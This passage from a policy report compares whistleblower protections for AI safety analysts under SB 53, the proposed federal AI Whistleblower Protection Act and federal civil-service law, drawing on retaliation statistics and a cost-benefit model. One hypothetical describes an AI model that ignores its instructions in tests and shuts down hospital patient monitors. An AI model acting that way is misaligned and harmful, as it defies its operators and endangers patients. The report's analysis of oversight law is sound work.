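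Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. An analyst can therefore get a warning past the manager who rejected it, and perhaps to directors who would not otherwise have seen it.

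Her anonymity may not last. If only three people tested the model, her manager can probably guess who wrote the report, and LawAI notes that nothing expressly forbids a company from trying to find out. She may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 forbids retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. A sincere analyst who misread her data could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and dismisses her.

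A warning may lead to no action even when the law protects the person who gives it. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports, lacks clear powers to make them change their conduct. Federal employees have a somewhat better option, because the OSC can require an agency head to investigate a credible disclosure and report back.

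The Attorney General may pass an analyst's disclosure to other parts of government, but the public cannot obtain it under California's public records law. SB 53 requires annual reports with anonymised information about these disclosures, beginning in 2027, so at the end of 2026 there were no official figures on how often employees had used the law.

### What happens if the company retaliates

An analyst who sues under SB 53 benefits from the same standards of proof as a federal whistleblower. She must show that her whistleblowing was a contributing factor in her dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a court for an injunction, which could restore her job while the case continues. To get one, she must show reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the law, and the judge must consider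 whether her dismissal would discourage colleagues from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. The injunction may be the most useful remedy in SB 53, because an analyst who returns to work within weeks may still be able to influence a release. The company could still dismiss her for unrelated conduct, though, which could lead to a new dispute over whether that conduct was unrelated.

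The law also imposes duties on developers before anyone reports anything. They may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, and they must tell covered employees about their rights, for example by posting a notice at work or sending a yearly notice that employees acknowledge.

If the analyst wins, the court may award her lawyers' fees. A large developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million each time it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, although only the Attorney General can sue for that money. Retaliation falls under the Labor Code, which caps the civil penalty at $10,000. A company could therefore be fined 100 times more for ignoring its framework than for firing the analyst who reported it. The analyst's own claim for damages may worry the company more. But SB 53 does not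 forbid compulsory arbitration, so a company whose employees have agreed to arbitrate disputes could probably keep most of that claim out of open court.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, names Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as the main sponsor of the House version.

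The Senate version, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), has the number S. 1792. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, regardless of their role, the business's revenue or the size of its models. They could report three kinds of problem:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology at or beyond the state of the art
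- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The bill sets no minimum number of victims. Its danger standard uses the same words as the Whistleblower Protection Act, so courts could draw on earlier rulings such as those in Teresa Chambers's case.

An analyst could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Within the company, she could go to her supervisor or to anyone she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or deal with the problem.

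If the company retaliated, she would first complain to the Department of Labor under the procedure in an existing law for airline workers. That law gives an employee 90 days to complain and uses the same two standards of proof as SB 53. If the department found reasonable cause to believe her, it would have to order the company to take her back provisionally, even if the company objected and asked for a hearing. Courts have disagreed about whether a judge can enforce such orders. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury decide.

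The federal bill gives an analyst years to sue over retaliation, with an absolute limit of ten years after it happens. But she must first complain to the Department of Labor, and she would probably have no case if she missed the airline law's 90-day limit for that complaint.

An analyst who won her case would get her job back with her seniority intact, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or require her to arbitrate first.

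Supporters of the federal bill argue mainly that employees learn of dangers before anyone else and that companies can silence them by contract. Sen. Coons (2025), one of its Democratic sponsors, quotes Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation as arguing that employees' first-hand knowledge matters to public safety and national security. According to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it.

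### The company's response to the danger

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but propose many amendments. For a safety analyst, their most important objection is to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". A civil servant only has to reasonably believe that a danger exists, but under S. 1792 an AI analyst would also have to argue about what her company had done about it. Gitau and colleagues say this requirement has no precedent in federal whistleblower law, and they expect courts to take years to settle its meaning. Meanwhile, a company could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that she had no protection.

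The problem may be worst when an analyst first reports a danger. Suppose she discovers on Monday that a model can break into hospital networks and tells her manager that afternoon. The company has not yet had time to respond, so it has not failed to respond appropriately. If her manager dismissed her on Tuesday, the company could argue that the bill did not protect her warning. She could reply that the dismissal was itself an inappropriate response, but it came after the warning.

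The requirement has a possible justification, since it encourages employees to give the company a chance to fix a problem before they go to the government. But it also applies to reports inside the company, where it discourages employees from giving the company that chance by making the earliest warnings the riskiest. The bill's reasonable-belief test would soften the requirement, because an analyst would only have to show that she reasonably thought the response was inadequate. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would still be simpler.

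### Other gaps in the federal bill

Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover researchers at independent evaluation organisations, who often test unreleased models under an unpaid partnership with the developer. If such a researcher told a regulator that a developer had published only its favourable results, S. 1792 would probably stop her employer from punishing her. But the developer does not employ her, so it could cut off her access to its models without violating the bill.

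Congress has corrected a similar problem before. Sarbanes-Oxley did not at first clearly cover employees of listed companies' subsidiaries. Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Grassley was one of two senators who objected, and Congress amended the law in 2010. Gitau and colleagues suggest that S. 1792 should cover anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

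The bill also does not specify whether back pay, which it doubles, includes shares that an employee would have received if she had kept her job. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in equity. If an analyst has a salary of $250,000 and equity that vests at $500,000 a year, and her case lasts two years, double back pay is $1 million when only salary counts. It is $3 million if equity counts too and the share price has not changed. Gitau and colleagues think courts might well include equity, but they consider the law too unsettled for an employee to rely on.

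Even the larger sum might not deter a company with billions in revenue. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, as well as prison sentences for individuals who knowingly retaliate. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $500 million per violation. That would be a far stronger deterrent than back pay, although the money would go to the government, not the analyst.

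They recommend adding several further protections to the bill. If a company punished an analyst within 90 days of her report, the punishment would be presumed to be retaliation, as under California law. The bill would protect someone who refused to break the law or who helped a colleague make a disclosure, as federal civil service law does. It would also cover violations of state AI laws, let the government extend the stay of a foreign worker who lost her visa through retaliation, and forbid companies to use secrecy agreements to discourage reports.

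Their proposal for injunctions is less urgent than they suggest, because the airline procedure already allows provisional reinstatement under the bill before an analyst has won her case. An injunction would still be valuable, because courts have more settled powers to enforce one.

Finally, they want limited protection for analysts who go public when official channels have failed, would be futile, or would be too slow to prevent a serious danger. They describe a right to disclose directly to the public as unprecedented in the United States, but federal civil servants already have a version of it, as the air marshal's case showed.

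### The bill in Congress

Congress had not enacted S. 1792 by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the bill will lapse then unless both houses pass it first.

Two other proposals appeared in mid-2026. The first was in the House draft of the annual defence bill, which the Armed Services Committee planned to consider on 4 June. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes the proposal as a programme to record and investigate AI incidents within the Department of Defense. The programme includes protected disclosures, but the details are vague, and it covers the department's own use of AI rather than the conduct of AI companies.

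The second, the Great American AI Act, is much broader. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft on 4 June to collect comments before formally introducing it, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its whistleblower section copies most of S. 1792, including the double back pay and the ban on forced arbitration. But it drops the provisions on security lapses and dangers, and defines an "AI violation" only as a violation of federal law. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the section as protecting people who report violations of federal AI law.

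The text of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the civil service law, a phrase the summary omits. Those paragraphs protect federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger or refuse an illegal order. If courts applied them to AI companies, analysts there would have the same standard as civil servants and would not have to show that the company had failed to respond. But Congress wrote the paragraphs for federal employees and job applicants, so a company could argue that they don't cover its staff's disclosures. Legislators could remove the uncertainty by stating the danger standard directly in the bill.

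The draft would also stop states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) expects this to affect frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says such laws would probably be the most affected. It adds that the draft lacks the notices of employees' rights and the anonymous channels that California requires.

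SB 53's transparency rules would be very vulnerable to preemption. Its employment rules might survive, since a rule against dismissing someone for a warning does not obviously regulate how a company develops a model. But they apply only to frontier developers, so a company could argue that they are part of the same scheme as the transparency rules. California's general whistleblower law would remain, because the draft exempts laws of general applicability. In the worst case, an analyst would lose SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risks, and a court would decide that the draft's reference to civil service law did not cover her.

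The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) calls the draft the best chance yet of significant federal action on AI, but reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

### The two measures beside federal employment law

| | Tenured federal employee | SB 53 | S. 1792, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Most career employees who have completed a qualifying period, outside intelligence agencies and policy posts | Employees of frontier developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors of almost any business |
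| Subject matter | Violations of law, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, substantial and specific dangers | Dangers from catastrophic risks, violations of SB 53's transparency rules | Violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses, failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers |
| Recipients | Anyone, unless the material is classified or a statute forbids its disclosure | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues who can act |
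| Burden of proof in a retaliation case | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence from the employer | The same | The same |
| Forum | OSC and then MSPB, or MSPB directly for a removal | California courts | Department of Labor, then a federal court if there is no decision within 180 days |
| Interim relief | MSPB may suspend the agency's action, and an employee who wins before a judge normally returns or receives pay during review | Court injunction on a showing of reasonable cause | Provisional reinstatement by the Department of Labor |
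| Remedies | Job, back pay, compensatory damages, lawyers' fees | Damages and other Labor Code remedies, lawyers' fees | Job, double back pay, compensatory damages, lawyers' fees |
| Does dismissal need a cause? | Yes | No | No |

The burden of proof is nearly the same in all three systems, so it would rarely explain why an analyst won under one and lost under another. S. 1792 offers a jury trial and more money than a civil servant can usually recover, but an analyst gets neither if the bill doesn't cover the matter reported or the person who received the report.

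### One warning under four sets of rules

Suppose an analyst tests an AI model that maintains hospital computer networks. In some tests, the model ignores its instructions and shuts down patient monitors throughout a building. She estimates a one-in-ten chance that this will happen in a real hospital within a year. If it does, she expects it to kill or seriously injure about 20 people and cause $30 million in damage. No law forbids using the model.

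This comparison places her in four hypothetical jobs. Two are at a federal agency that runs hospitals and plans to install the model. She has tenure in the first and holds a Schedule Policy/Career post in the second. The other two are at the company that developed the model. She is a covered employee under SB 53 in one and under S. 1792 in the other, assuming that Congress has passed it. For simplicity, only the law named protects her in each company job.

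The analyst first tells her manager. If she has tenure, that warning is probably a protected disclosure, because she can explain how patients would get hurt, the harm is fairly likely and soon, and the Whistleblower Protection Act sets no minimum number of victims. If she is in the Schedule Policy/Career post, neither the statute nor the First Amendment protects the same warning, and she can complain of retaliation only to the agency itself.

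SB 53 does not protect her, because her estimate of 20 people and $30 million falls far below the law's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Her report might qualify if her data also show a real chance that a faulty update would reach five hospitals at once and injure 100 people, and she says so. SB 53 requires a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale, which need not be her central estimate. If she reports only the average to avoid sounding alarmist, she may give up her protection.

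Under S. 1792, the federal AI whistleblower bill, the number of victims does not matter, but the company can argue that it had not yet failed to respond when the analyst gave her warning. Her position improves if her manager rejects the warning and she repeats it to a vice-president who could delay the release.

Her manager rejects the memo, and she writes to a member of Congress. If she is tenured, her tenure and the Whistleblower Protection Act still protect her. In the Schedule Policy/Career post, she formally keeps the right civil servants gained in 1912 to give Congress information, but that provision contains no procedure for enforcing it. She might also have a First Amendment claim, and it may be stronger for the letter than for the memo, because writing to Congress is less clearly part of her job than briefing her manager. A court would then weigh her interest in speaking against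 the agency's interest in running its operations.

SB 53 still does not cover the analyst, and even a warning about 100 victims might not qualify if a court decided that a member of Congress was not a "federal authority". She would be safer writing to California's Attorney General. S. 1792 protects her best at this point because it names members of Congress as recipients, and her manager's refusal to act gives her reasonable grounds to believe that the company has failed to respond appropriately.

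Finally, she sends her test results to an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and asks it to repeat the tests. With tenure, she can usually make a protected disclosure to anyone, but a criminal statute forbids federal employees to reveal companies' trade secrets. If her results contain the developer's trade secrets, she might lose that protection. She could reduce the risk by describing the danger without the technical details. In the Schedule Policy/Career post, she again has at most a constitutional claim, which is weaker if the material is confidential.

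Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 lists outside evaluators as recipients, so the company could dismiss the analyst for sending them the results, and perhaps sue her for revealing trade secrets. If the company had hired the evaluator to examine this model, however, she could argue under S. 1792 that the evaluator's staff worked for the company and had authority to investigate. She could not make this argument under SB 53, because an internal recipient must be either a person with authority over her or another covered employee.

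Suppose her employer waits eight months and dismisses her for two late assessments. If she has tenure, the agency must give her notice and defend its reasons on appeal. It might instead charge her with sending out the test results without permission, and that charge could succeed. Even then, if the agency used chapter 75, the MSPB could find removal too severe for an employee with a good record. In the Schedule Policy/Career post, she cannot appeal to the Board.

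The company does not have to prove that the assessments were late unless she first connects her dismissal to a protected disclosure. She made no disclosure that SB 53 protects, but she can rely on her letter to Congress under S. 1792 if she can show that the company knew or suspected she had written it. After eight months, the timing alone may not show that the letter contributed to her dismissal.

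## What complaint records and surveys show

Federal and private-sector employees who accuse an employer of punishing them for whistleblowing rarely win a ruling. The table shows first rulings only. The MSPB figures come from its *Annual Performance Report for FY 2025* (2026). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints for the Labor Department and publishes the outcomes under each law. The California figures come from the news organisation CalMatters (2023). Federal fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year.

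| Who ruled | Kind of claim | Period | Claims | Employee won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSPB judges | Individual right of action | Fiscal 2025 | 118 | 6 (5%) |
| MSPB judges | Retaliation raised in a direct appeal | Fiscal 2025 | 57 | 0 |
| OSHA | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Fiscal 2018–2023 | 475 | 9 (2%) |
| OSHA | Airline whistleblower law | Fiscal 2018–2023 | 343 | 13 (4%) |
| OSHA | Nuclear whistleblower law | Fiscal 2018–2023 | 93 | 2 (2%) |
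| California Labor Commissioner | Retaliation under state labour law | 2021 | 237 | 9 (4%) |

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would use the airline law's complaint procedure. The nuclear law is relevant because it protects workers who report safety problems.

The MSPB's rate is not really better than OSHA's. OSHA's totals include complaints it dismissed because they were late or not covered by the law, while the MSPB's 118 leave out cases its judges dismissed on such grounds. Including those would reduce the success rate for individual rights of action to between 2% and 4%. The zero for direct appeals does not mean that every employee lost, since a judge can reject the agency's charges or reduce the penalty without finding retaliation.

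Sarbanes-Oxley has the longest record. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined every decision from the law's first three years and found that OSHA had ruled for 13 of 361 employees, or 3.6%. By June 2010 the total was 25 wins and 1,066 dismissals, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010). Congress then extended the law to more employees of subsidiaries and gave employees more time to file complaints, but the success rate in 2018–2023 was still about 2%. The changes may have helped people with good claims while also bringing in more weak ones.

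On appeal, administrative law judges at the Labor Department ruled for six of 93 employees in Moberly's study, and a review board later overturned three of those wins, according to Accounting Today's *SOX whistleblowers open to retaliation*.

Federal employees can appeal MSPB decisions to the Federal Circuit, which affirmed 91% of the Board's decisions that it ruled on in fiscal 2025. That figure covers every kind of case, including pensions, so it does not show how whistleblowers fared. One whistleblower lost in *Young v. Department of Defense*, where the court held that the whistleblower statute did not protect her against personnel actions that came after her termination, according to MSPB's *Case Report November 18 2025* (2025).

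### Settlements

Far more employees settle than win. In fiscal 2025, Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) judges closed 605 individual right of action appeals alleging retaliation. Of these, 108 ended in a settlement and at most 11 in a ruling for the employee. MSPB's *Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026) gives lower totals, perhaps because it separately counts cases that came back for a second decision, but its settlement rate is nearly the same, at 88 of 512 cases.

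Private employees settle about as often. Between 2018 and 2023, settlements resolved 156 of 803 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints (19%), 81 of 484 under the airline law (17%) and 43 of 159 under the nuclear law (27%). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found a similar pattern across all of OSHA's whistleblower cases in fiscal 2007. OSHA's data showed that 21% ended favourably for the whistleblower, nearly always through a settlement, but GAO thought the true figure might be about 19% because OSHA had misrecorded some settlements.

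These totals do not show what the employees received. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* describes one agency's chief financial officer, who complained to the agency's leaders, its inspector general and Congress, and then lost their security clearance and job. The settlement included $600,000. Another employee disclosed dangers to patients and alleged that the agency responded with a reassignment and a poor rating. That person received money, restored leave and a new position.

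A new position may be a good result for an analyst, but it can leave nobody in her old job to press the warning. A settlement can address the danger as well, however. One member of a medical staff who alleged retaliation settled for the cancellation of a suspension, payment of legal fees and a full investigation of how physicians oversaw patient care.

The Office of Special Counsel resolves most successful complaints by negotiating with the employee's agency. From fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2025 it asked the Merit Systems Protection Board only once to order corrective action for an employee. In 2025 it persuaded agencies to delay action against employees 44 times and obtained eight such delays from the board.

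Its success rate has fallen sharply, for reasons that may have little to do with how it treats a good complaint:

| Fiscal year | Complaints closed | Cases with a favourable outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,390 | 295 | 12% |
| 2022 | 2,382 | 310 | 13% |
| 2023 | 2,879 | 289 | 10% |
| 2024 | 3,768 | 318 | 8% |
| 2025 | 6,210 | 295 | 5% |

These figures cover all prohibited personnel practices. Whistleblower retaliation accounted for 219 of the 295 favourable cases in 2025. The number of favourable cases barely changed over the five years, while the number of complaints more than doubled. Many of the extra complaints may have come from probationers dismissed in the mass dismissals of 2025, which the OSC had decided were not prohibited practices. The OSC may also have been unable to pursue more good cases because it had only about 123 staff.

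### Why employees lose

The MSPB publishes its judges' reasons. In the 118 individual right of action cases, judges found no protected disclosure in 28, no personnel action in seven, and no sign in 24 that the disclosure had contributed to the agency's action. They did not rule on four. The other 55 employees proved their part of the case, but agencies met the clear and convincing standard against 49 of them.

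Agencies also won all 25 direct appeals that reached this stage, bringing their record to 74 wins out of 80 under a standard that is meant to be demanding. This could be because agencies settle when their evidence is weak, so judges mostly see strong cases, or because judges apply the standard too leniently, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

Moberly examined the reasoning in the written decisions from early Sarbanes-Oxley cases. He and his assistants recorded more than 100 details of each decision, and when they independently coded the same 52 OSHA cases, they agreed on 96% of the entries. Most employees lost before anyone decided why their employer had acted. Procedural and legal grounds accounted for 67% of OSHA's rejections and 95% of the judges'. Many claims failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary or had reported fraud in general instead of securities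 fraud.

Other employees lost because they missed the deadline for complaints, which was 90 days at the time. Late filing explained 18% of the losses at OSHA and a third of those before judges. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also give AI workers 90 days. An analyst could easily spend that long looking for a lawyer or waiting for an internal investigation to finish.

OSHA investigators and the judges differed most in cases where they considered the employer's reasons. The investigators ruled for the employee in 11% of those cases and the judges in 56%, although the judges' figure is based on only a handful of cases. Moberly concluded that OSHA was misapplying a burden of proof meant to favour employees, partly because it lacked the resources to investigate properly. Corporate defence lawyers told the Center for Public Integrity that the complaints themselves were the problem. The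 gap between investigators and judges supports Moberly, but it may also exist partly because employees with stronger evidence were more likely to appeal.

### How long a case takes

The OSC closed 89% of its complaints within 240 days in fiscal 2025. MSPB judges decided 56% of initial appeals within 120 days, even though the Board received 20,335 that year, about four times its usual number. Many of those decisions did not end the dispute. At the end of September 2025, about 1,037 cases were waiting at headquarters, and the Board lacked the quorum to rule on them.

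An employee who uses every stage can expect to wait years, even without an unusual delay. *Winfield v. Navy* (2025) concerned a Navy employee who first complained to the OSC, which closed his case in 2022. He appealed to the MSPB that August, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit issued its opinion in August 2025.

California's Labor Commissioner was even slower. By April 2023 the office had 4,878 retaliation claims awaiting investigation, and lawyers said the office had told them it was hearing cases from five years earlier. Amy Yu, a lawyer who represents workers in Los Angeles, filed a claim for a client in early 2021 and heard nothing until the end of 2022. By then the client had disappeared and the case was no longer viable.

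In 2020 Lizzet Aguilar complained to the state and county that a McDonald's in Los Angeles was making staff work without masks and not telling them when they had been exposed to Covid-19. The restaurant fired her and three colleagues that September. More than two years later, in February 2023, a hearing officer ruled that the four should get their jobs back. The officer awarded Aguilar more than $14,700 for lost hours, as well as back pay and $10,000 in penalties. Seven months after the ruling, she was still waiting to return and had been asked to reapply.

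The newest retaliation report the California Department of Industrial Relations lists covers 2021, so it cannot show whether the 90-day presumption introduced in 2024 has helped employees. OSHA's figures are old too, and in May 2026 its *Data and Statistics* page still showed fiscal 2023 figures first.

The Labor Department may also reorganise its investigations before Congress gives it any AI cases. A proposal for fiscal 2027, described on JD Supra, would leave OSHA with 76 whistleblower staff, about two-thirds of the current number, to handle claims under the main workplace safety law.

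With waits this long, an analyst would need a temporary order to return to work in time to affect a release. The OSC's 52 delays in 2025 show that employees can obtain one, though not often.

### Tenured employees and probationers

None of these records compares tenured dissenters with untenured ones. The MSPB's annual report comes closest, because it separates appeals by dismissed probationers from appeals by tenured employees against removals and other serious penalties. The OSC describes probationers as "at-will" employees.

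| Fiscal 2025 | Appeals decided | Dismissed | Settled | Decided on the merits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removals and other serious penalties | 2,480 | 1,690 (68%) | 425 (17%) | 365 (15%) |
| Dismissals of probationers | 3,535 | 3,498 (99%) | 37 (1%) | 0 |

Nearly a third of the appeals in the first row led to a settlement or a ruling on the merits, compared with 1% of the probationers' appeals. Most of the difference comes from the law, because an agency that has to prove its case has a reason to negotiate.

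The comparison is limited because it covers people dismissed for any reason, of whom whistleblowers are a small minority, and because 2025 was a very unusual year for probationers. It also doesn't identify who in either group had spoken up before losing their jobs. But it shows how much tenure adds to the whistleblower protection both groups have.

Few appeals come from agencies that employ many engineers. The MSPB decided 13 involving NASA in fiscal 2025. Six settled, judges dismissed four, and NASA won the other three. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had two appeals and won the only one that reached a ruling. The MSPB's tables do not show what jobs these employees held or whether any of them had raised a safety concern. OSHA's tables sort complaints by statute, so they would not identify complaints from AI analysts either.

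### Whether anyone investigates the warning

An employee can win a retaliation case while the danger she reported remains. The OSC therefore runs a separate programme for the disclosures themselves.

In fiscal 2025 the OSC received 2,535 disclosures and sent 23 to agency heads for investigation. It also forwarded 49 reports to the president and Congress, and in 30 of them the agency had confirmed at least part of what the employee said. That proportion is high because agencies have little incentive to confirm accusations against themselves, although the OSC had already screened out the weakest disclosures.

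In one of the confirmed disclosures, employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration revealed that the agency had labelled active mines in US Pacific territories as "abandoned" and so avoided inspections that federal law required. The Labor Department's inspector general issued an alert about miners' safety in 2024, before the investigation had finished. Whistleblowers at an agricultural research centre in Maryland reported broken lifts, a lack of running water and fire suppression systems that did not work, and an investigation confirmed their account.

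These employees got an outside body to take up a danger their own agencies had neglected. Since the OSC sends so few disclosures for investigation, an analyst cannot count on the same response. She would have a better chance pointing to a missed inspection or a broken sprinkler than disagreeing with colleagues about a probability.

### People who never complain

Success rates cover only the people who file. Suppose an agency retaliates against ten analysts. Four say nothing, five settle through the OSC, and the last takes her case to the MSPB and loses. The Board's record would show a success rate of zero, although five of the ten analysts received settlements.

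The Merit Systems Protection Board points out that agencies often settle while a complaint is at the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), so the individual right of action appeals that reach the board's judges are ones in which the OSC did not seek a remedy. Moberly acknowledges that his study also leaves out disputes that the parties settled or dropped before anyone filed a complaint.

A retaliation claim can go unrecorded even when a worker sues. Sandra and Veronica Barreno, sisters who worked at a Los Angeles restaurant, sued over unpaid overtime, which the restaurant's chief executive denied owing. Veronica also said the restaurant had cut her hours and taken her tips after earlier complaints. Their lawyer thought retaliation would be hard to prove and left it out of the suit. The sisters did not complain to the state either, because a workers' group knew about the state's backlog.

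In November 2022 the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, published a survey of 1,000 California workers. Thirty-eight per cent said they had experienced a violation at work, but only 10% had reported it to a state agency. Many said fear of retaliation would stop them from reporting one. CalMatters, which describes the survey, does not give its response rate or question wording, and the group was campaigning to make retaliation claims easier to win. The workers had a wide range of incomes and jobs. A well-paid AI analyst might find it easier than they would to hire a lawyer, but might also have more to lose.

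An increase in complaints can be good news. In Federal News Network's *Office of Special Counsel has ‘growing staffing concerns’ amid record caseload*, Stephen Kohn, founder of the National Whistleblower Center, attributed a record number of cases to the special counsel's efforts to publicise his work. Kohn argued that people stop coming forward when they see that friends who complained got no relief. If he is right, a more effective system might attract more complaints without raising its success rate.

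### Managers' doubts about dismissing staff

Just as some employees keep quiet because they expect to lose, some managers keep poor performers because they expect to lose on appeal. The White House cited survey figures on managers' doubts about removing poor performers to justify Schedule Policy/Career, but its order does not name the surveys or give their sample sizes, response rates or questions. These omissions matter because a supervisor who says she "could not" remove someone might mean that the process would take six months, that her own superiors would not support her, or that she would lose the appeal.

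The appeal records do not support the last of these fears. The MSPB's judges decided 714 appeals on the merits in fiscal 2025. Of these, 196 involved OPM, and nearly all of those were about pensions. In the other 518, the judges upheld the agency 454 times (88%), reversed its decision 52 times, and reduced or changed the penalty 12 times.

Managers could reasonably argue that agencies win because they bring only their strongest cases, and that a win after a year of paperwork is still a burden. They might also regard a settlement as a defeat, and settlements outnumbered rulings by 425 to 365 in appeals against removals and other serious penalties. The records cannot show whether managers are right, because nobody counts the dismissals they decide not to attempt.

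## Models and natural experiments on job security

Complaint records leave out the analysts who kept quiet. To estimate how job security affects these analysts, researchers have modelled the decision to speak and studied the effects of legal changes that made dismissal harder or less costly.

### The analyst's calculation

Suppose speaking raises an analyst's chance of dismissal by *d*. Dismissal would cost her *L*, and she could expect to recover *R* through the law, which is her chance of winning or settling multiplied by the amount she would receive. Speaking also raises the chance that her employer averts the danger by *q*, and she values averting it at *B*. She gains by speaking if

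*q* × *B* > *d* × (*L* − *R*)

The table compares two analysts, using invented figures. The civil servant earns $190,000 a year and has few other possible employers, so if she were dismissed she would lose a year's pay and part of her pension, and would earn less afterwards. The AI researcher has $1.5 million in unvested shares, but a rival company has offered her a job with shares worth $1.3 million.

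| | Tenured civil servant | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of dismissal | 5% | 15% |
| Loss from dismissal | $900,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected legal recovery | $180,000 (20% of the loss) | $20,000 (10% of the loss) |
| Expected cost of speaking | $36,000 | $27,000 |

The researcher's risk of dismissal is three times as high, but speaking up costs her less on average because of the rival's offer. Her expected cost becomes the higher of the two once dismissal would cost her more than about $267,000. If the rival replaced only half of her shares, for example, dismissal would cost her $750,000 and her expected cost would rise to about $101,000. She may also be wrong to count on the offer, since the rival may lose interest if she becomes known for fighting her managers.

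The civil servant's low cost of speaking depends on her tenure. If she lost her tenure and her legal remedies, and her added risk rose to 15%, the same as the researcher's, speaking would cost her $135,000.

Neither woman will speak unless she expects it to do some good. If an objection has a 5% chance of changing the decision (*q* = 0.05), the civil servant will speak only if averting the danger is worth at least $720,000 to her. Most of the people she would protect are strangers, so that value depends on how much she cares about them. If her managers never change their minds, *q* is zero, and her only reason to speak is a wish to do her duty, however secure her job is.

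The average loss also doesn't fully measure how frightening a risk is. A 5% chance of losing $900,000 may frighten someone with a mortgage much more than a certain bill for $45,000, even though the average loss is the same.

A warning can instead protect a poor performer who already expects dismissal, because her employer may hesitate to fire her for fear of a retaliation claim. In that case *d* is negative, and she gains by raising a danger she does not believe in. A strong rule against retaliation therefore encourages some false alarms as well as true ones, and an employer has to investigate both.

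### What happened to people who exposed fraud

Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of the risks employees face when they report wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In a 2007 draft, they found that employees had detected 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16% and the media 14%. The consulting firm Fulcrum Inquiry (2007) quotes the study as finding that, in 82% of cases with an identified employee whistleblower, the employee alleged being fired, forced to resign or given significantly different duties.

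The 82% figure rests on employees' allegations, and the sample contains only frauds that became public, so it does not reliably estimate an analyst's own chance of retaliation. The sample would omit an employee whose manager corrected a false invoice after she told him about it, as well as one who gave up after a single conversation.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, used lawsuits, a professional networking site and background checks to trace a larger group of up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act. The Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. They report that employers investigated the alleged fraud in 6% of cases and fired the employee in more than a third. In the long run, the whistleblowers' income was about 8.6% lower, while their expected award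 was about $140,000.

An 8.6% loss on the civil servant's salary is about $16,000 a year. If she also spent a year out of work, she would lose about $350,000 over the following decade, and her expected cost of speaking would fall from $36,000 to $14,000, well below the researcher's. But if her added chance of dismissal were one in three instead of one in 20, the expected cost would rise to about $94,000. The risk of dismissal therefore matters at least as much as the size of the loss, and it is harder to estimate for technical dissent. A manager accused of fraud by an employee could go to prison, while one who rejects a safety assessment may only face embarrassment.

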